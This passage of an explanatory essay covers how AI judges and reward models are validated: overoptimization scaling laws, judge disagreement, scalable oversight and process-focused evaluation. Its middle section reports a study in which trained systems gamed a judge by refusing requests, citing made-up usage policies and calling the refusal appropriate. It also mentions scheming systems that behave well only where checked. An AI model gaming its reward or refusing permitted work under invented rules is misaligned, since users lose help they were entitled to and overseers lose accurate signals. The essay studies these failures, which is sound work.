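A simple rule that uses no model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. This is a weak test of the rule, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made an unexpected change, which is what the rule detects. A fairer comparison uses the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data. The rule caught 24 of them, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and the versions of the judge based on the original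 model caught between six and nine.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The two annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy, even after they met to agree on their criteria. None of the four automatic methods matched the final policy labels better than a rule that calls every conversation compliant. When annotators disagree this much, a judge's low score may be due to the labels as well as the judge.

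### Letting a model play the ideal

Researchers can also create a target they can consult. They choose a model, treat its scores as the true reward, and use it to label pairs of outputs. They then train a smaller reward model on those labels and optimise a system against the smaller model. Because they have the true reward in this artificial setting, they can measure how it changes as the system is optimised.

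Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. One way they optimised was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from what it would originally have produced. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average true reward followed the curve

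R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the system is no better than it was before any optimisation. For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and falls.

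Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. If the true reward were normally distributed and the proxy only added independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would on average rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy's score. Choosing higher scores would then never do harm on average, so the decline in the true reward means that the proxy's errors must have been of some other kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a system on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

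More recent work asks how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the greatest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the limit set by the data by only 41 per cent.

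Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward. The formula fitted well, but for their smallest proxy a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though this doesn't test the effect of errors that annotators share. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

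All these experiments leave out the errors people make in judging what they value, because the model's scores are correct by definition. They measure only the errors that arise between the labels and the optimised system.

### When the stand-in fails

Other researchers use a stronger judge to check the judge that supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to score its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to a separate set of questions. On that set, the score given by GPT-4o mini climbed to 72 per cent, while the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In a similar experiment with scientific questions, the score given by Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

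Yang and colleagues accept that Claude's score is not the truth, so they rely on the two scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not cover a judge whose errors change as the answers change.

That happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which treated gpt-oss-120b as the true judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Systems trained with judges that scored answers immediately showed the familiar rise and fall. Systems trained with judges that reasoned first reached very high scores, even from gpt-oss-120b.

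The systems exploited the judge by generating refusals instead of answers. Each refusal stated that the user's request broke a usage policy, included a made-up policy to match, and then described the refusal as appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, another judge. In a creative-writing test, a system based on a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90 per cent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

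The training succeeded by the experiment's definition, since the target was gpt-oss-120b's score. It counts as a failure only because people can read the replies and see that they don't help anyone. If no one could have judged the replies, the researchers might have reported an excellent system.

Liu and colleagues also found that testing the judges beforehand was a poor guide to how they would affect the systems that learned from them. Once trained, both types of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of ordinary answers, but they had very different effects on those systems, presumably because the systems learned to give new kinds of answer.

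Similar declines occur when the true answers are real, which suggests that the declines in these experiments don't come merely from using models as the truth. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model learned legal reasoning from a proxy reward, and its accuracy on 320 questions with known answers fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only four. Its answers also became longer and used more citations and legal phrases. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, such studies use different tasks and measures, so they are evidence of a common kind of failure, not of a single law that covers them all.

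### Supervisors who know less than the system

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They can practise now on questions that some experts can grade. Suppose medical students use an AI assistant to assess summaries of cardiology articles, while cardiologists withhold the correct verdicts. If the students are right 60 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with the assistant, and cardiologists are right 90 per cent of the time, the assistant has closed two-thirds of the gap. Researchers can run the same test with a weaker language model in place of the students.

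In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith uses the term *scalable oversight* for methods that use AI to extend people's ability to evaluate work, such as breaking a task into smaller parts or having AI systems debate the answer. He doubts these methods will be enough for sufficiently difficult questions. He suggests that a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new string theory research, even if they could divide the work and listen to debates about it. He is more hopeful about supervising research at the level of today's best experts, and thinks experiments can test the limits of each method.

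The AgentJudgeBench results allow a rough comparison of weak and strong supervisors. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the smaller judges, assessed the much stronger GPT-5.4's plans for hard tasks without the key, and its scores matched the program's 79.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged its own plans, the figure was 79.8 per cent. All six judges reached similar figures on hard tasks without the key, so the strong judge seems to have had the same difficulties as the weak one, and the result doesn't mean that a small model is a good supervisor.

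A weaker system can also learn to fool a stronger judge, as an 8-billion-parameter model did with gpt-oss-120b. A test of supervision should therefore include systems that have learned to win the supervisors' approval. If the medical students do well with an honest assistant, we still don't know how they would do with one that is rewarded for misleading them.

### Judging the process instead of the output

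Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it. Researchers assess a colleague's work in a similar way, because they usually have good evidence that he is trying to get it right. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they need to check its outputs more carefully.

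Carlsmith describes process-focused evaluation of AI systems as a problem of generalisation. People can check a system's work in some fields, and want to know how it will behave in fields where they can't. They can study how its behaviour changes across situations, or examine its internal workings. Both kinds of evidence become less reliable if the system is *scheming*, or deliberately misleading people to gain power, because such a system could behave well wherever it expected someone to check.

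Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, proposes testing the procedure that produces AI systems. Developers would run the same training program in many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants. For each world, they would write a test for failure, such as whether someone used the AI to kill everyone. They could then let each simulation continue to see the long-term consequences, an experiment that would be too dangerous to run in reality.

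If the training program fails in a fraction ε of possible worlds, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen worlds is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row is less than 5 per cent, so 299 successes are good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The developers would need about 3 million worlds to get equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a million. Each world requires a complete training run, and Kalai says making this efficient enough is an open problem. He presented the idea in a short talk and said there was no paper yet.

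The guarantee applies to the real world only if it could plausibly have been drawn in the same way as the test worlds. Kalai argues that many varied simulations are safer than one detailed simulation, which provides no guarantee if it is wrong. But variety helps only if it includes the features that cause failures. If all the simulated inhabitants are language models that overlook the same kind of deception, 299 successful worlds provide no more evidence about that deception than one does.

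### Whether easy cases represent hard ones

Cases with known answers are usually easy to grade because they have features such as short answers, quick results or facts that experts agree on. The same features may make them easier for a judge. If so, testing on these cases would overestimate the judge's accuracy on other cases, however many were tested. Carlsmith is particularly worried about research that nobody can test by experiment or proof, such as philosophy and long-range strategy. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree.

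A developer who makes no assumption about the ungradable cases can still find a range for a judge's overall accuracy. If experts can grade 80 per cent of the cases and the judge is right on 95 per cent of those, its overall accuracy lies between 76 and 96 per cent. To narrow the range, she needs evidence about the other 20 per cent.

She could test the judge on increasingly difficult cases and see how fast its accuracy falls. In AgentJudgeBench, every judge did worse as the tasks became harder, and accuracy fell about 1.5 times as fast without the key. But the size of the decline is difficult to predict. When the judge QwQ-32B assessed plans by Llama 3.1 8B without the key, it matched the program on 91.2 per cent of easy tasks and 86.8 per cent of medium ones. Another fall of the same size would have given 82.4 per cent on hard tasks, but it matched on only 76.6 per cent, partly because many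 of the medium tasks were hardly more difficult than the easy ones. Developers would also struggle to predict the decline on cases that nobody can grade, because they wouldn't know how much harder those cases were.

Another option is to wait for the outcome. People may not be able to tell today whether a business plan is good, but in five years they will know whether it made money. Researchers already score language models' forecasts this way when the events happen soon. Carlsmith argues, without offering measurements, that waiting for distant outcomes is slow and yields few data points. The outcomes may also be a biased sample. If doctors see only the summaries that a judge has passed, they can't learn from patients' results whether the judge rejected any good ones.

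The best evidence supports a third approach, in which experts grade a sample of the cases the judge will face, with extra effort on the difficult ones. Im selected some conversations partly by how the automatic methods disagreed, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. This exposed errors that the judge's near-perfect consistency had hidden. In the solar-cell study, grading a sample of the database system's answers separately would have shown that Opus accepted nearly half of that system's mistakes, and that an error rate of 11 per cent should not be applied to its answers.

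This approach is less reliable where experts disagree, as Im's two annotators often did about whether an agent had followed the policy. They resolved every disagreement in a meeting, but two other people might have resolved some of them differently. Where experts can't determine the right answers, developers can look for features that make the judge fail elsewhere and check how common those features are in the answers that can't be graded. If a judge tends to accept precise figures from a database query whether or not the query was right, and most of the ungradable answers contain such figures, its accuracy on the gradable answers probably overstates its accuracy on the ungradable ones.
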